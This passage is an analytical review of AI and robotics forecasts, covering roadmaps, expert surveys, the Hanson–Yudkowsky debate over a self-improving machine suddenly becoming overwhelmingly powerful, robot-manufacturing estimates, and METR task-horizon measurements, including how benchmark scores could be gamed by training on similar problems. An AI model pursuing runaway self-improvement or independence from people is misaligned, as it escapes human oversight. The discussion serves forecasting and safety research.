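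Kellett (2009) wrote *Roadmap to the Future*, an article for the robot industry's trade association. He expected robots to spread through the economy, but called this future "highly contingent" on new technology, which would require enough spending on research. He also noticed that a European roadmap made the same argument for spending in Europe, so each group could cite the other as a reason to act quickly.

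Some of the goals make sense only as aspirations. The 2013 edition calls for an after-school robotics programme in every public secondary school by 2018. That was up to governments and schools, and it didn't happen. Another goal was for manufacturing processes to use only 10% as much energy by 2028 as they had in 2010. This is physically impossible for making steel from ore, because separating iron from oxygen takes about a third of the energy a typical mill uses. A forecaster would have noticed the problem, but someone setting an ambitious target might not have checked for it.

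The conditional wording also makes missed forecasts hard to interpret. According to Robohub's *Capitol Hill event welcomes revised robotics roadmap* (2013), the first roadmap inspired the $50 million National Robotics Initiative. Christensen, Okamura and colleagues put total spending on the initiative's projects by 2016 at more than $150 million. Roboticists could reasonably argue that this was too little to produce humanlike hands. The roadmap's 2013 edition noted that South Korea, a much smaller country, had been spending $100 million a year on robotics research and education.

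Driving is a better test because lack of money was not the problem. General Motors alone spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, over sixty times what the National Robotics Initiative had spent on all its projects by 2016. Google, Ford and others also spent billions. The roadmap's funding condition was met many times over, but the goals for 2018 and 2023 were still missed, so the driving dates were too early even with enough money. Christensen blamed a patchwork of regulations for much of the delay. That may explain why some services opened late, but it doesn't explain why the cars needed so many years of testing.

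The 2024 edition was pessimistic, mostly about the United States. According to its summary, the country had fallen from fourth to tenth in robot adoption since 2009, and China had bought 52% of the robots sold the previous year. The government had ended the National Robotics Initiative, and the robotics group in Congress had been inactive since May 2019. The editors concluded that robotics was no longer a national priority and asked for it to become one again. They did not assess the earlier goals in the summary.

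The AI panel wanted to reassure a public it considered too worried about radical outcomes, while the roboticists wanted to excite officials they considered not interested enough. Thrun could have agreed with both documents without contradicting himself. The difference in tone would have misled a forecaster who treated them as independent assessments of the speed of progress.

### Polls of researchers

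In March 2009, two weeks after the meeting at Asilomar, researchers and enthusiasts attended a conference in Virginia on artificial general intelligence, meaning machines with the broad abilities of people. *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 of them. The median respondent thought there was a 10% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. A machine passes the test if judges can't tell its conversation from a person's. Respondents moved these dates by only a few years when they imagined a huge increase in funding, which is surprising if money matters as much as the roadmaps imply.

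On a lenient reading of the question, this small group's median forecast was about 15 years too late. An outsider would have expected the group to be too optimistic, because its members had chosen to attend a conference on building such machines. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in five-minute conversations. Expert judges with more time would set a harder test, and passing it would not make a machine as capable as a person in other ways.

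*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a larger set of predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, 95 in all, going back to 1950. The predicted dates spanned many decades, but more than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like past predictions that had already failed. If so, there would be almost no point in asking experts when human-level AI will arrive.

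The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake, which AI Impacts noticed and Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged. The published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column that showed whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to other kinds of justification, and thought it showed whether the person was an expert. When AI Impacts sorted the people by occupation, it found clear differences. Researchers working specifically on general intelligence expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, as the contrast between the Virginia poll and the Asilomar panel would suggest.

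The correction shows that groups of experts differ, but it doesn't show which group is right. People who work on general intelligence may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic. And most of the predictions in the collection couldn't be scored because their dates were still in the future.

### Which skills the experts misjudged

Forecasts about particular tasks can be checked sooner. AI Impacts helped run a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, whose answers about fractional progress it later compared with Hanson's. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) published the survey's forecasts in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Three of those forecasts can now be compared with what happened.

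| Task | Median forecast, 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A two-legged robot beats the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets | 2028 | In April 2026 a robot ran a half-marathon at a faster pace than the human 5 km record |
| A robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | Robots in 2026 are still slower and need people to correct mistakes |
| A machine matches the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | By late 2025, AI systems were scoring above the best human entrants on recent papers |

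The researchers' median forecasts were within about two years on running, at least four years too early on laundry, and about 25 years too late on mathematics. A few dozen people answered each question, and they disagreed widely, so the medians are imprecise. Still, the pattern resembles Moravec's paradox in that calculation and reasoning arrived sooner than expected and manual work arrived later. A forecaster who concluded from the mathematics forecast that experts underestimate progress, and so moved the laundry date earlier, would have made the laundry forecast worse.

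Later surveys gave earlier dates for AI in general. At the end of 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. Such a large change in one year suggests that recent progress had surprised the researchers and that the previous forecast had not been well founded.

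The Forecasting Research Institute has more direct evidence of underestimation. In a 2022 tournament, it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) how likely an AI system was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts' average estimate was 8.6%, and the superforecasters' was 2.3%. In July 2025, AI systems from two companies reached the gold-medal standard. Unlikely events do sometimes happen, but both groups' forecasts were also too low on other tests of AI in the tournament.

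In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports a newer survey, from April and May of that year. The median expert put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are for machines that outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so they don't cover cleaning a bathroom or folding a shirt. The institute has also written that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

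## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on sudden change

The AAAI panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, but its interim report didn't explain why. Three months before the panel met at Asilomar, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began arguing at length about the same question on their shared blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for a machine improving itself very fast.

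Their largest disagreement was whether a single machine could go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky would put it above 10%. They agreed on much else, including that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. Neither relied on computing power alone. Yudkowsky had once extrapolated hardware as Moravec did, but stopped after deciding that a machine built differently from a brain might need a very different amount of computing.

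### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It asks investors for millions of dollars to fund repeated rounds of improvement, and plans to keep the best results to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

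The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team gave a superb demonstration of the mouse, video conferencing and linked text to a thousand computer professionals. Most of what they showed eventually became ordinary. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

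Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. He gave the economic version of this argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Even a spectacular improvement to one part of a machine usually improves the whole only slightly. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve most smoothly of all. World output from 1950 to 2003 fits this description, since no single technology visibly changed its growth.

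Engelbart's failure is only one case. His tools also helped people whose own abilities stayed the same, which is roughly why Yudkowsky thought the comparison with a self-improving machine was absurd.

### Three growth rates and a possible fourth

Hanson also took the outside view of economic history. He divided it into long periods of steady growth separated by short transitions to a much faster rate.

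| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings during the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60-fold | 10 by 2008 |

The foraging figure is based on population, because nobody can measure what foragers produced. The forager population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years, a factor of 400, or between eight and nine doublings.

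If another transition followed this pattern, growth would speed up by a factor of 60 to 250. Hanson wrote that the world economy would then take between a week and a month to double. His factors give about three weeks to three months, and doubling every week would require a speed-up of nearly 800. Hanson also noted that the industrial era had already lasted as many doublings as the earlier two eras, so the next transition might be overdue.

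The outside view led Hanson to expect rapid change. If the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he expected output to be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign. He thought the most likely cause was machines that could replace human labour, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and a factory could make such workers far faster than parents and schools can. He expected the first of these machines to be software copies of scanned human brains. But he rejected the idea that one machine or team would get far ahead of everyone else.

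Two past speed-ups are very little evidence for the size of a third. Suppose that the logarithms of speed-ups follow a bell curve, as statisticians usually assume for such numbers. The standard 90% range for the next one then runs from a twentyfold slowdown, with the economy doubling every 300 years, to a 300,000-fold speed-up, with the economy doubling every 26 minutes. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* that his data only "weakly" suggested a new era within a century, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he called the data on the early eras "pretty poor". During the debate, he estimated a 25% to 50% chance that the pattern would not continue.

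### Yudkowsky's protected level

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for problems that closely resemble many earlier ones, such as estimating how long a project will take. He thought it failed for anything really new, because people would only argue about which earlier cases were similar. In those cases, he thought forecasters should reason about causes and draw only loose conclusions, and only where the arguments strongly favored one side. He called this the weak inside view. It might justify saying that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time should halve.

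Yudkowsky's causal argument was that the processes behind past improvements had themselves stayed mostly the same. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but they did not improve natural selection, with rare exceptions such as the invention of sex. People produced science and technology, but their brains have the same parts as the first farmer's. Yudkowsky called the part that does the improving but stays the same the protected level. He argued that a machine that could rewrite its own design would have no protected level, because everything that made it good at improving things could itself be improved.

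Yudkowsky therefore thought Hanson was drawing the wrong graph. Plotting progress against time assumes that whatever produces the progress will keep working at the same speed. Computers, for example, had improved steadily for decades, but human engineers had designed them. Yudkowsky would be "downright indignant" if minds running a million times faster took over the engineering and progress did not speed up.

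That is hard to dispute, but people with much the same brains as foragers brought about both of the great speed-ups in Hanson's own table. If growth can accelerate 250-fold while the protected level stays the same, other changes matter too, and perhaps matter more.

### Which past events resemble a self-improving machine

Hanson compared self-improving machines with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said farming set "too low a standard" and thought the only comparable event was the appearance of the first self-copying molecule. Nothing in the universe had accumulated improvements until then, and one kind of chemistry went on to take over the planet. He used the example to show how large the change might be, not how fast, because one can't estimate a growth rate from a single event four billion years ago.

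The past event a forecaster chooses for comparison nearly determines the forecast. Farming and industry spread widely, and nobody kept them secret for long, so a forecaster who starts with them will expect many people to share in the next change. Starting with the origin of life suggests a single winner, because all life on Earth seems to descend from one ancestor, with no trace of any rivals. Yudkowsky complained that calling brains, farming, industry and self-improving machines all "singularities" came close to assuming the thesis. Hanson replied that every forecast depends on choosing which features matter, and that economists had spent decades testing their choices on other cases.

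Hanson found one way to test Yudkowsky's choice. If improvements to the process of thinking matter most, the largest accelerations in human history after culture should have followed the inventions of writing and science. Hanson counted writing among the great innovations that left the basic growth rate unchanged. Science is harder to judge because it may have helped cause the Industrial Revolution.

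Hanson also listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. One of the most important was how much information leaks, because rivals can copy what they can see. The evidence so far supports him on this point, since the two companies whose systems reached the mathematics olympiad's gold-medal standard did so in the same month. But Yudkowsky was describing a machine that does its own research, and people still do much of the research in the field, so this evidence doesn't test his prediction directly.

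Hanson trusted the experienced researchers who thought machine intelligence was many decades away, and he later polled veterans to quantify their view. He expected machine intelligence to come from copied brains, while Yudkowsky expected it to come from programs that people had designed after some deep insight. The systems that have advanced most since then are large neural networks trained on data, which fit neither description well.

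### Jumps worth a century of progress

Part of the dispute is about how often technologies suddenly depart from their earlier trends, which researchers can measure. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), AI Impacts looked for discontinuities, meaning single jumps worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. The group searched for inventions that seemed likely to have caused one, found a measure with historical data, and compared each new record with the old trend. For example, if a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

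The researchers examined 38 trends. Fifteen contained a jump of a century or more, but in some the earlier data were too patchy to show a clear trend. They judged that 12 of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such jump that was a clear break with the past. Ten events caused all of these breaks.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the intercontinental missile, and a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures.

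Most of these did not transform anything right away. The Great Eastern never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The size of a jump can also depend on the curve the researcher fits. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an ordinary exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that better matched the accelerating growth of warships.

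The flight is the most useful example for judging robots. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, at which point they beat the fastest liner by a factor of about four. Similarly, a household robot could become steadily more reliable, but few people might buy it until it was good enough to leave alone, after which sales might rise abruptly. That rise in deployment would not show that the robot's abilities had also improved abruptly.

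In the study, the average trend had 0.001 clear century-sized jumps a year, which is about a 3% chance of a jump over 30 years. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its rates as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. But the 3% applies to one measure chosen in advance. At that rate, someone who watched 50 independent measures for 30 years would have a 78% chance of seeing a jump in at least one.

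Measuring a jump by the years of earlier progress it equals also makes it look larger in slow fields. Before 1945, explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as earlier explosives, a jump AI Impacts puts at roughly 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. On a measure that doubled every year, the same jump would equal only 11 years of progress. A machine could therefore make a large jump in ability and still fall far short of the study's 100-year threshold.

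Two of the trends involved AI. The neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest and helped start the deep learning boom was less than ten years ahead of trend, although the trend was based on only two years of results. Chess programs showed no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. These cases suggest that important advances in AI can arrive without a sudden jump in the usual measures. They don't rule out Yudkowsky's scenario, because neither involved a machine that improved its own design.

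### When improvement feeds on itself

Yudkowsky illustrated feedback with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed, the distance it covers grows linearly. If its speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered, that distance grows exponentially. But economies already grow exponentially, so this kind of feedback isn't enough for an explosion.

A simple model shows what would be enough. Suppose that machines do all the research on improving machines, so the amount of research done each year is proportional to their ability. Let *C* be all the research done so far, and suppose that every doubling of *C* produces *r* doublings of ability. Ability is then proportional to *C*ʳ, and

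time for *C* to double ∝ *C*/*C*ʳ = *C*^(1 − *r*).

If *r* is 1/2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, as with the wheelbarrow. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, all the others would follow within the second year, until something outside the model, such as a chip shortage, stopped them.

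Yudkowsky had the same kind of threshold in mind when he predicted a curve that was either flat or "FOOM". He knew of programs that fell below it, such as optimizing compilers, which translate other programs into machine instructions and make them run faster. Such a compiler can speed itself up once, but the faster version finds the same improvements as the old one, so a second pass gains nothing.

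One objection was that each further gain in intelligence might need exponentially more work. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and that each step towards human intelligence had not taken exponentially longer than the last. This is some evidence about brains, but much weaker evidence about research by machines. It also comes from the only lineage we know reached human intelligence, and lineages that stalled would provide different evidence.

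By 2026 the question was no longer purely theoretical, because AI laboratories were publishing measures of how much of their research their systems did. These measures are hard to convert into a rate of progress, and the laboratories are assessing their own products. If machines did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, so automating the last few tasks matters far more than automating the first half. The speedup would be smaller if people had to check the machines' work or experiments had to wait for computers.

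Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration. That is evidence against a runaway process having already begun, but it is not a forecast. In the model, values of *r* just below and just above 1 are hard to tell apart at first. After five doublings, the next would take 1.4 times as long as the first if *r* were 0.9, and 0.7 times as long if it were 1.1. Irregular progress could easily hide a difference of that size. Forecasters also cannot infer feedback just from AI systems completing increasingly long tasks, since more money and chips could have the same effect.

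### How many robots a software jump could reach

Suppose Yudkowsky was right about software, and a program appeared tomorrow that could control a robot as well as a person controls their body. Its owners could copy it to every suitable robot overnight, but few such robots exist. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimated that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total.

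In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how fast factories could make more.

| Kind of robot | Built in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Extending the trend for humanoids gives about 75 million a year by 2031. Epoch AI doesn't trust that figure, because current numbers are still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, since customers use them for inspection and security.

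The researchers used wartime production to estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became useful. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose 1.4- to 2.2-fold. If demand for robots jumped similarly at the end of 2027, manufacturers would be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

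They then considered the obstacles. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although a Western company could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and between 40,000 and 120,000 people to run them.

Most parts are plentiful, but high-precision reducers are not. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The typical humanoid, as Epoch AI models it, uses six of one kind, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. Even if every one went into a humanoid, there would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025. Hands as complicated as those Tesla is developing could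 triple the number of reducers each robot needs, whereas simple grippers would avoid much of the problem.

Allowing for these limits, Epoch AI considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would need unusually good luck. The wartime comparison therefore gave a faster forecast than an analysis of parts and factories, so the outside view isn't always the more cautious one. The comparison may also be wrong, because wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, while robots that could replace workers might attract far more money than any war.

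Billions of people do physical work. If manufacturers were making 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and doubled their output every year after that, they would pass a total of one billion in early 2037, about nine years after the jump in software. That assumes none of the robots wear out.

### Robots that build robots

Epoch AI mostly left out the possibility that robots would help build more robots. Forethought, a research group, focused on this possibility in a rough note published in May 2025, and described an "industrial explosion" in three stages.

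In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, perhaps through cameras and earpieces. Forethought estimates that better workers could double physical output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again, which it rounds to a tenfold increase. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robot factories. In the third, very small machines build things almost as living cells do, and can therefore multiply much faster. The case for this stage rests mostly on analogies with insects and bacteria.

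Forethought estimates that, at the start of the second stage, the number of robots would double in about a year. One calculation starts from American manufacturers, who in 2022 produced about half as much value as their machines and buildings were worth. If all of that value went into more machines and buildings, the stock would double in two years, and better management by AI might halve the time. Another calculation compares a robot's price with the value of its work. A humanoid that works day and night at twice a normal worker's pace could do work worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months, though Forethought lengthens this estimate because somebody would also have to build the new factories.

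Both calculations make optimistic financial assumptions. The first assumes that people consume none of what the factories make. The second uses today's wages, but if millions of robots did the same work, pay for that work would fall and each robot would take longer to pay for itself. Forethought is also not entirely settled on the answer, since an appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years" for the first doubling.

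The later speed depends on how quickly robots get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Forethought expects, based on the record of other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. Thirty doublings, a billionfold increase, would take just under six years. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, the same increase would take nearly ten years. If the first doubling took three years instead of one, all these times would triple.

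| | Epoch AI | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs production | Ordinary engineers, managers and workers | AI systems |
| Robots building robots | Mostly left out | The main cause of growth |
| Period | Three years after demand jumps | Until machines reach physical limits |
| Main limit | New factories and reducers | How fast machines can reproduce themselves |
| Result | 5–10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030 | Doubling in about a year at first, later in days or weeks |

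The two estimates mostly describe different periods, so both could be right. Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to the first few years, because robots have to exist in large numbers before they can do much to build others. Forethought's estimate depends on robots that can do every job in the chain, from mining to repairing the machines that make gears. One job that still needed people could delay all the others, as the last few tasks do in research.

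### Whether intelligence can replace experience

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee revisit Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement, using robots as the example instead of UberTool. Cotra, of the research organisation METR, thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could keep themselves running and growing without any people. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

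Lee has seen working machines spread slowly. About six years earlier, he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he thinks repairs, human help and thin profits all contributed. He expects a humanoid to take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots. Durability strongly affects how many robots can be in use at once. Factories that make 10 million robots a year can sustain 30 million if each lasts three years, but fewer than 200,000 if each lasts a week.

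He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. This applies Hanson's argument about thousands of small insights to chips. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on such jobs because it's profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by reading and trial and error. She also thinks software holds back today's humanoids more than their bodies do.

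Neither Cotra nor Lee can point to a case that settles the question, since no machine has yet had to learn a whole industry without its workers. But they disagree about how many people an almost fully automated economy would still need, which a forecaster could track before then. Cotra thinks it could be thousands. Lee thinks it would be many more, perhaps tens of millions, though he isn't sure of the number. He argues that even if robots did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there for the remaining 1%.

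## The task-length trend of 2025 and 2026, and whether robots follow it

Cotra and Lee argued mostly from examples, because neither had a measure of how close AI systems were to doing without people. Cotra's employer, METR, publishes a narrower measure, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster towards the end. This measure is a better basis for extrapolation than Moravec's computer speeds because it records what machines have done, but it covers only work done on a computer.

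### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and METR later enlarged the set of tasks.

METR writes self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then pays people to do the tasks and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Each AI system then attempts every task several times.

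The next step is to fit a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses one equivalent to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*h*)^*β*),

where *L* is the length of the task, and METR chooses *h* and *β* to fit each system's results. When *L* equals *h*, the success rate is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *β*, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 0.86, the system completes 88% of tasks a tenth as long as its horizon and 12% of tasks ten times as long.

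Finally, METR plots the logarithms of the horizons against the systems' release dates and draws a straight line through the record-setters. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the time since then and *d* is the doubling time.

A five-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, though people often think it means that a system can work alone for five hours. The system usually finishes much sooner than a person would. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Repeated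 attempts would therefore help GPT-5 less than they help someone filming an unreliable robot.

### From five hours to a working month

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. The AI company Anthropic released the model in November 2025. A working month is 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, so the horizon would have to grow by a factor of 31.3, or 4.97 doublings, to reach it. How long those doublings take depends on the year the trend line begins.

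| Line begins in | Doubling time | Time for 4.97 doublings | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 974 days | Late July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 651 days | Early September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 442 days | Early February 2027 |

The first and last dates come from the same measurements but are almost a year and a half apart. A longer period averages out more noise but includes years when companies trained AI systems differently. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending.

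Writing for METR (2026) that January, one of the measure's original authors still expected the length of tasks AI could complete to double every six to seven months and reach a working month in 2030, as originally forecast. Another METR researcher, already less comfortable with this slow rate, calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Only a month after making forecasts for the year, the researcher thought the ones about software looked much too conservative.

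The forecast also depends on the starting measurement. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With the 89-day doubling time, that range means models would reach tasks of a working month between late October 2026 and the start of May 2027. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Even a 20% cut would delay the forecast date by only four to nine weeks, far less than the difference the starting year makes.

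Claude Opus 4.6, a later record-setter, shows how hard it is to choose between the lines. For its release in early February 2026, the 89-day line predicts a horizon of about nine and a half hours, and the 196-day line predicts about seven. METR measured 11 hours 59 minutes on all its tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes on the ones it had kept private. Most of the gap came from five public tasks in AI research. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that kind of problem. Whether a forecaster thought progress was ahead of the fast trend or close to the slow one could therefore depend on a handful of tasks.

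### After the old tasks ran out

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. No task in the set took a person more than 30 hours, so METR could not have confirmed a month-long horizon even if a system had reached one.

In November, METR published a broader set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that are much longer and more open-ended. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when AI systems designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the systems were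 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results suggest that the older trend describes work that suits AI systems. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answer, as it could for all of METR's original tasks. A program can't check whether a research direction is good, and finding out may take months.

The rate of progress may also have changed. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful,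 so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. If the finding is right and horizons follow the same pattern, even the 89-day line could underestimate the rate of progress.

### Too few long tasks

Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. By its own analysis, about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. The topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

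Random errors in estimated task length tend to make the best systems look more capable than they are. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, so a system that completes those tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it actually did. METR's rough correction lowers the 50% time horizons of the leading systems by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

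The doubling time is much less sensitive to such errors. If every horizon is too high by the same factor, the trend line moves up but its slope stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

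Errors that grow with task length could still distort the slope. For example, METR might have timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data. The trend is also hard to read over short periods. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* notes that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable.

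The shape of the curve is also uncertain. An exponential fits the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But growth could speed up later, and METR's author thinks there is a good argument that it eventually must, because a machine with fully general intelligence would have no limit on task length. In one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumption about how quickly growth speeds up moves the predicted arrival of an automated programmer between 2028 and 2050.

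### Whether ten times longer means ten times harder

To fit its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems failed it, then compared that difficulty with how long people took.

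The assumption held up well for most task lengths, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI system that could do typical two-minute tasks was already close to doing 30-minute ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows the two as equal jumps. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, so any trend line that starts there passes through this easier range.

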